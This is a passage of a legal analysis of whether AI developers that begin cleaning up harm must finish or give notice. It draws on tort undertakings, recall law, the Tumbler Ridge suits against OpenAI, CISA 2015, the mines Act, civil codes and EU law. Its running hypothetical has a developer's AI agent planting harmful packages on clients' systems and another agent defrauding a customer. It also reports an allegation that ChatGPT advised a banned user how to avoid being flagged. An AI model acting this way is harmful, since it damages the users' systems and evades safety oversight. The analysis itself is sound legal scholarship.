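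A false reassurance can supply what was missing in those cases. Severson & Werson also summarises a case in which a man asked a hotel to check on his wife because she was not answering his calls. A maintenance worker looked into the room and reported that nobody was there, but she was lying on the floor after an aneurysm. Her husband found her hours later. The appeal court sent the case back for trial because it was unclear how much the worker had undertaken to do. It could likewise matter whether the developer told an owner "we are looking into your system" or "your system is clean".

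### The rule on voluntary recalls

Product sellers have their own version of the rule. Under § 11 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to recall a product only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller chose to undertake one. In either case, the plaintiff must also show that the seller failed to act as a reasonable person would in carrying out the recall.

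Suppose a company sells 10,000 heaters, finds a fault that no regulator knows about, and decides to recall them. It writes to the addresses on its warranty cards and reaches 6,000 owners. It also has email addresses for another 3,000, but nobody thinks to use them. One of those 3,000 heaters starts a fire. The owner can sue over the careless recall. If the company had not attempted a recall, the owner might still have sued, but only over the fault or the lack of a warning.

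Critics can fairly say this penalises the company for acting. The owner of the burnt house never heard about the recall, did not rely on it, and was no worse off because of it. Section 323 would probably give that owner no claim, but the wording of § 11 requires neither reliance nor increased risk. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say nothing and wait for an order.

A comment to § 11 gives two answers. The first is the usual reason for the undertaking rule, that a person who starts a rescue may lead other rescuers to hold back. The second is that companies usually recall a product voluntarily because they expect a regulator to order a recall if they do not. A company that avoids an order this way should carry out its own recall properly. On this view, the careless recall did leave the heater's owner worse off, because it may have prevented a better one that the government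 would have supervised.

The objection seems overstated for other reasons too. The company only has to act reasonably, so it is not liable just because some owners ignored its letters. It can also still be sued over the original fault, which gives it a strong reason to get the heaters back. For most sellers, the added risk from § 11 is probably small compared with the claims a successful recall would prevent.

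The answer about regulators is weaker for AI. No American agency has a general power to order a company to recall a faulty model, so a developer that withdraws one may not be avoiding a recall order. The developer may also face little liability for the original harm, especially if the losses are purely financial. And § 11 applies only to products, which a model may not be. If courts did apply it to AI, they would do better to require proof that someone relied on the recall, or that an authority chose not to act because of it. Otherwise, an open-weight developer that asked users to delete a dangerous version, but carelessly failed to reach some of them, could be worse off than one that said nothing.

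### Promises that bind without negligence

A promise can create a duty even where negligence law does not. The leading internet case is *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), decided by the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began turning up at her workplace. She asked Yahoo several times to remove the profiles and heard nothing. The day before a local news programme was due to report the story, a Yahoo executive phoned her. According to Barnes, the executive said she would personally take the complaint to the right department and that it would deal with the problem. Barnes took no further action. About two months later the profiles were still up, and she sued.

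Her first claim was for negligent undertaking under the rule in § 323. The court dismissed it under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Removing a profile is something a publisher does, so by imposing a duty to remove it carefully, the court would have treated Yahoo as a publisher.

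Her other claim was for promissory estoppel, which makes some promises enforceable without a full contract. Under Oregon law, she had to show that Yahoo made a promise it could reasonably expect her to act on, and that she substantially changed her position by acting on it. The court held that section 230 did not bar this claim, since the duty would come from Yahoo's own promise, but it did not decide whether Yahoo had made one. It said the promise had to be as clear as a contract offer, and that neither a general policy of monitoring content nor an attempt to help a particular person would be enough.

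In later decisions, the Ninth Circuit has clarified how specific a promise must be. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), it let Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements pursue their claim that Meta broke promises in its terms of service to act against such advertisements, although section 230 barred their negligence claim. *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) involved an anonymous messaging app that had told users it would reveal the identities of people who harassed others and ban them. The plaintiffs, including the estate of a teenager who had killed himself after being bullied on the app, alleged that the company never did so, and the court let their misrepresentation claims proceed. But in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the court rejected a claim based on the dating app's statement that it aimed to provide a safe and secure environment, because the statement was too general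 to count as a promise to do anything specific.

These decisions mainly concern content that users post, and it is uncertain how far section 230 applies to what an AI system produces, but their treatment of promises is still useful. "We take safety seriously" would probably not commit a developer to anything, but "we will remove this package from your server by Friday" might well bind it. The server's owner would have to show only that the developer made the promise, that the owner acted on it, and that the developer did not keep it, without having to show that the engineers were careless.

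Promissory estoppel is also not limited to physical harm. If a developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer and the developer promises to reverse the transfer, the customer may have a claim based on that promise even if the fraud itself gave them none. The court can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, so the customer might recover only what they lost by waiting for the reversal.

### Monitoring users and banning accounts

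Developers also watch for people who misuse their systems, and several lawsuits now depend on what developers must do when they find one. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. After the shutdown, the shooter opened a second account.

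Families, survivors, the school district and the province have sued OpenAI. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 cases before the federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. According to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them, but his apology does not establish that the company was legally required to.

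Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, makes the best-reported argument for a duty, and it does not depend on an undertaking. He relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also pointed out that none of the more than 10,000 messages it had counted mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

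The same facts could support a claim that OpenAI had assumed a duty. On that theory, a company that builds a system to detect violent users, and employs people to review what it finds, has undertaken to protect the public and must do so carefully. The Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Sall v. T's, Inc.* provides some precedent. Lightning struck a golfer at a course whose staff watched the weather and sounded a horn to call players in, and the court sent the case back because a jury had to decide whether the staff had breached a duty under § 323. By contrast, the Kansas court in *Cunningham* refused to make an ice-cream shop warn customers about storms they might meet on the way home, or shelter them.

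Unlike the golfer, who could listen for the horn, the people at the school did not know that OpenAI was reviewing the account, so they could not have taken the company's silence as a sign of safety. They were like the traveller who had never heard of the watchman. OpenAI could also argue that it reviewed accounts to enforce its own rules, which is a narrower undertaking than protecting everyone a user might attack.

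Increased risk would be hard to show as well. If OpenAI had never monitored anyone, the shooter would have kept the first account and the police would still have heard nothing. The plaintiffs might reply that the ban taught the shooter to be more careful. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* describes a magazine's report that ChatGPT gave advice on the second account about how to avoid being flagged again. The allegation is serious if true, but it fits the duty of someone who helped create a danger better than the duty of someone who abandoned a rescue.

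As of 5 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty to warn. Her order of 3 December, reported in CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), concerned only whether the chat records should stay secret. She called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue" in the cases. She was due to hear OpenAI's separate motion arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia on 17 December.

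OpenAI contends that British Columbia's law is also at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Courts in England and other Commonwealth countries often speak of an "assumption of responsibility" rather than an undertaking. *Assumption of Responsibility* (Nolan, 2019) gives the example of an architect who owed two friends a duty of care after using her professional skills to help them for free. Canadian courts also look closely at who the undertaking was for. In *1688782 Ontario v. Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), sandwich-shop owners sued a meat supplier for business they lost after it recalled contaminated meat. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by five votes to four, that any undertaking to supply safe meat was for the benefit of the people who ate it and did not extend to the shops' profits. Applying British Columbia's law would therefore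 not obviously help plaintiffs who had never heard of OpenAI's reviews.

OpenAI faces similar suits in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It asked the court to dismiss the amended claims in November 2026.

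Courts have good reasons not to infer a duty to warn from monitoring alone. Such a duty would repeat the problem with recalls, because a developer that looked for dangerous users and misjudged a case could owe millions, while one that never looked would owe nothing. (Congress wrote section 230's good-samaritan clause partly in response to a related worry about websites that remove offensive posts.) A developer afraid of liability might also report large numbers of harmless users to the police.

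The arguments against a duty to continue are weaker when the developer has told people what it will do. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that, after the shooting, OpenAI committed to notify authorities about credible threats. Governments and police forces can now plan around that commitment. If a police force cut back its own monitoring because of the commitment, and OpenAI then quietly dropped it, the victims of a later attack would have a much better argument than the present plaintiffs, who were harmed before OpenAI made the commitment.

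### The six untreated systems

The six owners' claims depend largely on what the developer told them. Suppose the developer starts its clean-up on a Monday and stops that Wednesday. A week later, the package wipes one owner's records, at a cost of $500,000. Assume that a court would treat the lost records as physical harm.

In the first version, the developer emailed all 15 owners on Monday, saying it was removing the package from every affected system and they did not need to do anything. The email was an undertaking, and the owner relied on it by leaving the package alone. When the developer stopped, it had to use reasonable care not to leave the owner unprotected, which it could do by finishing the work or giving proper notice. A clear email on Wednesday with instructions for removing the package would probably have been enough, since the owner would have had a week to act.

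If the developer said nothing, the owner should win, provided it can prove it would have dealt with the package otherwise. It might show that its own technician could have removed the package in an afternoon. An owner with no technician and no money to hire one would have more trouble proving this, because the package might have wiped its records even if the developer had never written.

Notice must also be useful. A message sent an hour before the records disappeared would not give the owner a real chance to protect them. If only the developer had the tool to remove the package, reasonable care might require handing over the tool or finishing the removal, so the duty not to leave people worse off would come close to a duty to continue.

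In the second version, the developer never contacted the six owners, who learnt about the clean-up only after the records were gone. The owner who lost the records has no claim based on the undertaking, because it did not rely on a clean-up it had never heard of and the package was no more dangerous than before. The owner may still claim that the developer had a duty to warn it because the developer's agent had created the danger, but that duty would be the same if the developer had cleaned no systems.

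There are two exceptions. Under § 42, reliance by someone other than the owner can be enough. If the company hosting the owner's system was about to remove the package but held off because the developer said it was dealing with it, the owner could invoke the host's reliance. The second exception would apply if the clean-up made the remaining packages more dangerous, for instance because each one was designed to start deleting files when it lost contact with the others.

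Under this rule, a developer that stays silent owes less than one that wrote to everybody, which may seem perverse. But a developer can warn people without promising to help them. It could tell the owners that the package is on their systems, explain how to remove it, and say that it may be able to help but that they should not wait. This would satisfy much of any duty to warn, and an owner who then did nothing could hardly claim to have relied on a rescue.

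In the third version, the owner had booked a contractor to remove the package on Thursday for $3,000, but cancelled because of the developer's email. The developer stopped on Wednesday and told nobody. This is the strongest of the three claims, because the cancelled booking proves that the owner relied on the developer and that the package would otherwise have been gone six days before it did its damage. The owner could seek the full $500,000, not just the price of the contractor. If the developer had given notice on Wednesday morning, the owner could probably have restored the booking, and the developer would owe little or nothing.

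The owner might also sue on the promise itself. That claim would matter if the court decided that wiped records were not physical harm. It would require a clear commitment, and "we are removing the package from your system, so please cancel any other work" is a very clear one.

The specimen clause does not clearly settle this third owner's claim. Under part 4, taking one protected act does not oblige the developer to take another, which seems to defeat the claim that it had to continue. But part 5 preserves duties under other laws or contracts, and the owner could argue that the undertaking rule is another law, or that a promise enforceable by estoppel is close enough to a contract. A drafter could settle the matter by letting the developer stop at any time but keeping it liable to people who gave up other protection because of what it told them, unless it gave them notice in time to get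 that protection back.

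## Statutes that deny a duty to continue and statutes that impose one

Statutes differ on when a helper may stop. In the United States, a company that shares data about a cyberattack may stop sharing at any time, but a charity with a federal permit to clean up an old mine is supposed to finish the cleanup. Under French law, anyone who takes charge of another person's affairs unasked must continue until that person can take over. The European Union requires some software makers to keep repairing their products for years, even if they never offered to.

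### What a no-duty clause does

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical data about threats with each other and with the federal government. In the invented example, the developer could use it to circulate the package's digital fingerprint and any internet address the package contacts. The Act's liability provision, *Protection from liability* (2024), 6 U.S.C. § 1505, bars suits against private entities for sharing or receiving such data in accordance with the Act and requires courts to dismiss any such suit promptly.

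Under § 1505(c), the Act may not be read to create a duty to share threat data or "a duty to warn or act based on the receipt" of it.

A voluntary scheme may still need this provision, because a law that makes helping safer also makes it harder to excuse a failure to help. Before the Act, a company that kept quiet about an attack could say that its lawyers feared a privacy suit. Once Congress had removed much of that risk, a plaintiff could argue that any reasonable company would share the information.

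Receiving data creates a similar problem. A hospital might get 10,000 fingerprints a day but have only enough staff to check half. If an attacker then used something from the unchecked half, a patient could argue that the hospital already had the warning. A cautious hospital would be better off never signing up. The clause answers both arguments as far as they rest on the Act, and § 1507 adds that the Act does not make anyone liable for choosing not to take part.

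### An immunity that keeps expiring

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress had not extended it further as of 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 originally ran for ten years, to 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. A law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively to the original expiry date (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it from the end of September to December. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year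 Cyber Sharing Law Extension*), but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

A company that shared data during one of the gaps could not count on protection at the time, although Congress granted it retroactively in February. The Act better protects sharing that took place before a lapse, because under § 1510 its provisions continue to apply to that sharing.

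A temporary remedial immunity would need a broader rule that covers any clean-up begun before the expiry date, including the part done afterwards. If the immunity covered only work done before it expired, engineers who had cleaned nine of 15 systems by then would risk liability for their work on the other six. A developer with a duty to continue would have to do that work without the protection that had persuaded it to start.

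### What the clause leaves standing

Subsection (c) stops a court from treating the Act as the source of a duty, but it leaves duties from other sources in place. If the developer's own agent planted the package, any duty to warn the 15 owners comes from having created the danger. Sharing the fingerprint under the Act does not create that duty, and discharges it only if the owners actually get the warning.

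The clause also does not clearly prevent a plaintiff from using the data as evidence. Suppose a hosting company has promised to alert its customers within 24 hours of finding malware. It receives the fingerprint on Monday, matches it to a customer's server on Tuesday and says nothing. The duty to alert the customer comes from the contract, and Section 1507 expressly leaves contracts in place. The fingerprint helps to prove when the company knew about the malware.

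Informal commitments are harder cases. If a developer sent small companies a weekly list of dangerous packages and then stopped without telling them, a company that had cancelled a paid service because of the lists could sue under the common-law reliance rule. Section 1505 gives the developer little help, because it bars suits "for the sharing or receipt" of data, and this suit is about the developer's failure to tell the company that the lists had stopped.

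Part 4 of the specimen clause is wider, because it also denies that *performing* a protected act creates a duty. Copying it would put undertaking claims in doubt, whereas a drafter who copied the 2015 Act's wording would leave those claims unaffected, perhaps without meaning to.

A no-duty clause also does not excuse harm that a person causes by acting. Protection from liability for that harm has to come from an immunity, and the 2015 Act's immunity is narrow. The Act permits a company to operate a "defensive measure" on another party's system with the owner's written consent. But Geltzer (2025), in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire*, points out that the liability protection covers monitoring systems and not operating defensive measures on them. So even if the clinic had agreed in writing to the removal that crashed its server, the Act would not block its $2 million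 claim.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance* (2024) confirms that the Act likewise permits more sharing than it protects from liability. A company that sends threat data to the government through the wrong channel may act lawfully but still have no immunity.

### Permits to clean up abandoned mines

The United States has tens of thousands of abandoned metal mines that still pollute streams, and many have no surviving owner who can be made to pay. Conservation groups were willing to clean up some of them but feared that doing so would make them liable for the pollution under CERCLA or the Clean Water Act, perhaps permanently. Congress offered them immunity in the *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act of 2024* if they committed to finishing the cleanup.

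The immunity comes with a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An applicant can get one only if it never owned or operated the site, had no part in creating the waste, and is not potentially liable for cleaning it up under any law. The EPA must refuse the permit if it finds a responsible owner or operator who can afford the work. Under the same rule, the developer whose agent planted the packages could never qualify, but the unrelated laboratory that offered to help could.

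The applicant must describe the pollution as it stands before work begins, which the Act calls baseline conditions. It must also submit engineering plans, a schedule, a budget and a plan for accidents. The EPA can approve only low-risk projects, and only if the applicant has shown that it "will complete the permitted work". Work must start within 18 months of the permit and "shall continue until completed", with pauses allowed for bad weather and other conditions that the permit lists.

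The applicant must back this commitment by showing that it has the funds to finish or by arranging a guarantee, such as a letter of credit, a bond or insurance. If the permit holder does not complete the work, the EPA can keep and use the guaranteed money. Hockey (2026) explained to prospective applicants in *Update on Program Process* that the form of the guarantee depends on the project and its funders.

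In return, the permit holder is exempt from penalties and clean-up costs under the two pollution statutes, both for the authorised work and for past, present and future releases from the site. This protection normally continues after the permit ends. It does not extend to other laws, so a neighbour can still sue for negligence if the contractor's digger knocks down their bridge. Remedial immunity would do almost the opposite, barring the neighbour's claim and preserving the claims over the original pollution.

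### Stopping halfway through a mine clean-up

The consequences of stopping depend largely on the condition in which the holder leaves the site, despite the seemingly absolute words "shall continue until completed".

Suppose the holder of a permit to remove 790 tons of mine waste from a stream bank removes 400 tons, runs short of money and leaves. The EPA can spend any financial guarantee the holder arranged on removing the other 390 tons, but the holder probably keeps its immunity. The Act disregards, for the purposes of the immunity, a breach of the permit that has no measurable adverse effect on water quality or other environmental conditions, and the stream is cleaner than it was before the work. The EPA might argue that a half-finished bank is an adverse effect compared with a finished one, but the neighbouring provisions measure harm against the baseline.

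If, however, the holder breaches the permit by digging where it should not, and arsenic in the stream rises above the baseline, the EPA must notify the holder and require it to take reasonable measures to restore the earlier conditions. A holder that fails to do so within a reasonable time loses its immunity.

The Act also gives volunteers several ways out. A volunteer can first get a permit that covers only sampling, then decide against the clean-up after seeing the results and keep its protection, provided that it has not left conditions worse. A volunteer with a clean-up permit may transfer it to another qualified volunteer with the EPA's approval. The EPA must end a permit at the holder's request if unforeseen events beyond the holder's control have made the work much harder or more expensive, and if the work may also leave the site worse than the baseline. Rising costs alone are not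 a listed ground for ending a permit, although the holder can ask the EPA to modify it.

These rules could be adapted to software without much trouble. Engineers who log in to the tenth system with permission and change nothing could leave freely. If they change something, they would have to leave the system at least as safe as they found it. For this to work, the statute would have to require them to record the system's condition before they change anything.

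### One permit in almost two years

The EPA may issue no more than 15 clean-up permits under the Act, in a seven-year pilot programme. By 2 November 2026 it had announced one, for the conservation group Trout Unlimited to clean up the Bodie Mine in Washington state. About 104 tons of waste a year had been washing into a creek there. The EPA approved the permit on 9 September (EPA, 2026), and the fieldwork was finished by October, according to the agency's *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Program*.

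Interest extends beyond that single permit. EPA's *Good Samaritan Program Update* (2026) reports ten meetings with potential applicants from seven states. But the Senate Energy Committee's *Good Samaritan Remediation Permit for the Bodie Mine Project*, a letter from the Act's sponsors, describes Bodie as the programme's first project application. Trout Unlimited may apply again for the 2027 season, and it expects state agencies to apply in 2027 or 2028 (Mehaffey, 2026, *New hope for the abandoned consequences of hard-rock mining*). The EPA plans to have all 15 permits in use within two to three years.

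It is too early to tell whether the obligation to finish deters volunteers. The EPA published its final guidance on financial guarantees only in March 2026, and money is an obstacle with or without the obligation. Trout Unlimited had to raise $500,000 from public and corporate sources for a small site. It had also spent two decades asking Congress for such a law, so its willingness to accept the terms is weak evidence of how a more reluctant volunteer would react.

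Willis (2026), in *The Bodie Mine Project*, puts the permit process at about 11 months from the first discussions with the EPA to the scheduled start of work, even though planning for the site went back to 2015 and much of the engineering was done. That delay is tolerable for waste that has lain beside a creek since the 1940s, but a package that reaches 20 new systems an hour would reach about 160,000 in the same time. An AI statute that borrowed from the mines Act would have to provide for approving responders before any incident, or drop the permit and keep only the rules on baselines, money and exit.

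The two cases also differ in how much is known about the work at the start. Congress imposed the duty to finish on people who had no connection with the pollution, which was fair because they had drawn up the plan themselves and knew how much work they were promising. Engineers who start removing packages may not know whether 15 systems are infected or 4,000, so an open-ended promise to finish could commit them to far more work than they expected.

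### Managing another person's affairs in France and Germany

French and German law cover volunteers through general rules in their civil codes rather than special statutes. These rules, which descend from Roman law, apply to a person who manages someone else's affairs without being asked. The traditional example is a neighbour who repairs an absent owner's roof after a storm.

Article 1301 of the French Civil Code applies to a person who knowingly and usefully manages another's affair, without being obliged to, and without the owner's knowledge or at least without the owner's opposition. Under article 1301-1, that person must use all the care of a reasonable person and must continue until the owner, or the owner's successor, is able to take over. For example, a neighbour who has taken the tiles off a roof to repair it can't leave it open just because they no longer want to do the work.

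The French duty ends when the owner can take over, which may be well before the repair is complete. If an engineer from another company isolates an infected server at a French clinic on a Saturday night, the engineer must keep it safe over the weekend. When the clinic's technician arrives on Monday morning, the engineer can explain what they did and go home, even if the package is still on the server. It is less clear what happens if the clinic has no technician and cannot afford one.

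The duty also seems to apply to each owner's affairs separately. When the developer cleaned nine systems, it did not begin to manage the affairs of the other six owners. It might have done so if it had told those six to leave everything to it, but this is debatable.

Two other rules soften the French duty. A court may reduce the damages that a careless helper owes, depending on the circumstances. Under article 1301-2, the owner must also reimburse the helper's useful expenses and compensate the helper for losses suffered in doing the work. American law usually gives no such payment to someone who protects another person's property uninvited, so a legislature that copied only the duty to continue would require volunteers to finish at their own expense.

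German law has no express duty to continue like the French one, though a helper who drops the work at a bad moment might breach section 677 of the Civil Code. That section requires the helper to act in the owner's interests, in light of the owner's actual or presumed wishes. Section 681 requires the helper to notify the owner as soon as practicable and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

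Under § 680, a helper who is trying to avert an urgent danger to the owner is liable only for intent and gross negligence. If the package was already deleting the clinic's records when the engineers removed it, § 680 would protect them from liability for crashing the server through ordinary negligence. If the package was dormant, the clinic could probably recover for ordinary negligence. This limit applies to the helper's liability to the person in danger, so it would not obviously defeat a claim by the accounting firm whose files were on the same machine.

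It is doubtful that a developer could use these rules for damage caused by its own agent. The French article covers only people who act "without being obliged to", so it excludes a developer that already owes the owners a repair. Acting partly in its own interest would not exclude a developer, because article 1301-4 allows for mixed motives and divides the costs in proportion to each side's interest. In 2019, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the lower standard of care in § 680 to the state in a case about sports teachers whose pupil had collapsed in class, because giving first aid was one of the teachers' official duties. A developer with an incident-response team and a legal duty to use it could face a similar objection.

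### European duties that begin with the sale

Under each of these rules, the duty to continue arises when someone chooses to help. EU product law instead places duties on the company that put the product on the market, so a maker cannot avoid them by doing nothing.

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform those who distribute and use the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028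 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 20 requires much less than a full clean-up. It concerns the AI system, so it could require the developer to disable the agent but would not require it to remove packages from a clinic's server. The provider may comply by withdrawing the system, so the article does not require it to keep supporting a product that customers depend on. Article 20 also applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that does routine office work may not be one.

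The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a duty to continue. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect directly or indirectly to a device or network. The manufacturer must deal with security flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. It must generally provide security updates free of charge, and it must tell buyers the month and year support will end. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

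A developer that sells its agent as an app for customers to install would probably owe five years of security updates under this rule. One that offers the agent only as an online service may owe none, because the Act covers remote processing only where a product needs it to perform one of its functions. An order to continue would be useless against a manufacturer that is about to close and so will be unable to comply, so the Act instead requires it to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes.

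The new Product Liability Directive takes a third approach. It can make a manufacturer liable for a defect caused by a missing update, although its recitals explain that it does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. But that defence fails if the defect is due to the lack of an update that was needed to keep the product safe and was within the manufacturer's control to supply.

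Suppose a developer sells an app in January 2027 and researchers find a dangerous flaw in it in 2029. The developer issues no update, and the app destroys a customer's family photographs. The customer may recover the cost of restoring them, even though the app was as safe as anyone could expect when it was sold. If the developer had issued an update and the customer had ignored it, the developer would have a good defense. The clinic could not recover under the directive in either case, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

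Together these laws suggest an answer to the objection that a duty to continue punishes those who start helping. If a legislature fixes in advance what a maker owes and for how long, it can set a more lenient rule for stopping any help beyond that, such as sending engineers into other people's systems.

### Four exit rules

The specimen clause needs a clearer exit rule for that further help. A drafter could replace part 4 with any of these:

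1. Free exit. An eligible person may stop at any time and is not liable for harm that results from stopping.
2. Exit with notice. An eligible person may stop after giving clear notice to everyone it told about the work and every owner whose system it has changed, in time for them to arrange other protection.
3. Exit after hand-over. An eligible person must continue on each system that it has begun to change, or has told the owner it will clean, until the owner or someone else is able to take over.
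4. Duty to finish. An eligible person must continue until it has removed the danger from every system that it knows to be affected.

Suppose the developer in the example has emailed some of the owners to promise a full clean-up, but stops after nine systems with the tenth system's security software still switched off. One owner has cancelled a contractor because of the email. Another never heard of the clean-up. The package later wipes both owners' records. The table shows what the developer must do about the tenth system and whether these two owners have a claim because the developer stopped. Any claims for the original harm are separate, and the table assumes that the law treats wiped records as a recoverable loss.

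| Exit rule | Tenth system | Owner who cancelled the contractor | Owner who never heard of the clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit | May leave the security software off | No claim | No claim |
| Exit with notice | Must tell the owner that it is off | Claim if notice came too late | No claim |
| Exit after hand-over | Must keep the system safe until someone can take over | Claim if nobody was able to take over | No claim |
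| Duty to finish | Must remove the package | Claim | Claim, if the developer knew of the system |

Free exit is easy for engineers to understand and suits the mere sharing of information, but it goes too far when combined with remedial immunity. The owner of the tenth system could sue over the decision to switch off the software only if that decision was reckless, and could not sue at all over the decision to leave it off. That owner would be worse off than if the developer had not intervened, the one result that the common law, the mines Act and the French code all try to prevent.

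Requiring notice burdens the developer little, and a prompt email would let the owner rebook the contractor. If the developer has no address for an owner, it could send the notice through the company that hosts the system. But notice helps only people who can act on it. A small clinic with no technician may read that its security software is off and still not have it back on a week later.

A rule requiring a hand-over would work better for that clinic. The developer would have to switch the software back on, or keep watch until a contractor arrived. It would also have to pass on its removal tool, a list of what it had changed and a warning about the crash on the earlier server. But some owners will not answer, and others will gladly let the developer keep working for free, so the rule needs an end point. A developer that has restored a system to its earlier condition, provided the tool and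 offered the owner a competent replacement could be free to leave after, say, 14 days. The law would also have to settle who pays the replacement. The developer should pay if its agent planted the package, but an unrelated laboratory could reasonably ask the owner to pay, as in France.

A duty to finish protects the most owners in theory, and it is the only rule that gives a claim to the owner who never heard of the clean-up. But it could also cause damage. One of the developer's nine removals crashed a server. If its engineers do not know why, they should responsibly stop before the tenth, and a law requiring them to continue might cause six more crashes. An owner may also refuse to let them in. The rule would need exceptions for both cases, much as the mines Act makes allowance for work that may leave a site worse. Even with those exceptions, nobody would know at the start how large the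 job is.

The developer whose agent planted the packages should have to hand over the work before it leaves. It has the logs and the removal tool, it probably already owes many of the owners something, and it chose to change their systems. The unrelated laboratory should only have to give notice before it leaves, provided it first undoes any change that has left a system less safe. It makes sense to require the developer to finish shutting down the agent itself, because the developer controls that work and can tell when it is done.

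## What current AI laws and bills offer a developer that acts

No AI law or bill found so far contains an exit rule like these, because legislators have paid little attention to repairs. The bills that would limit a developer's liability mostly reward steps it takes before release, such as testing its model and publishing documents about it. The bills that would expand liability mostly don't address repairs either.

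### The RISE Act's 30-day rule

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) offers developers immunity for errors in professional use. If a developer discovers "a new and material failure mode" after release, it must update the documents that describe the product and its known faults within 30 days. A developer that misses the deadline loses the immunity only if the delay causes harm after the deadline.

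Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its X-ray tool misses a certain wrist fracture in children. On 20 March a doctor relies on the tool and sends home a child with that fracture. The developer is immune, because it still has 11 days to update its documents. If the same thing happens to another child on 10 April and the developer still hasn't published an update, that child's family can sue, but they would have to show that an update would have changed what the doctor did.

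If the developer publishes the update on time but never fixes the tool, it keeps its immunity for later missed fractures unless leaving the fault in place was reckless. The rationale in the bill's findings is that professionals have a duty to understand the limits of their tools and need clear information to do so. That is reasonable where a doctor can work around the fault by examining wrist X-rays personally. But a repair would also protect children whose doctors never read the update, and the developer gets no extra legal protection for making one. It also takes on more paperwork, because deploying a new version starts another 30-day period.

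The bill could protect a developer from some claims over a bad repair, apparently by accident. If the new version finds wrist fractures but starts missing broken ankles, the immunity covers those "errors" on the same terms. An error also includes a product's failure to perform a task that the developer says it can do. A developer that withdrew a faulty legal tool might therefore claim immunity if a lawyer missed a filing deadline because the tool was unavailable and the lawyer's client sued the developer. But a court might doubt that anyone was "using" a product that had been switched off. The clinic in the invented example could still sue, because its loss came from engineers deleting a file, not from a professional's use of an AI product.

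The 30 days start when the developer discovers the fault, so the period may never begin for a developer that ignores complaints. A court might call deliberate ignorance reckless, but a developer that was merely inattentive would probably keep its immunity. Congress did not pass the bill before 1 December 2025, when it was due to take effect.

### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444 applies only to "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

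A developer could meet all the publication requirements by the day of release. If the developer deploys the model itself, the safety protocol has to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm and respond. But the shield requires the developer to follow the protocol only before release. A developer could promise to shut down a dangerous model within an hour, take a week, and keep the shield unless the delay meant that the developer had recklessly caused the harm.

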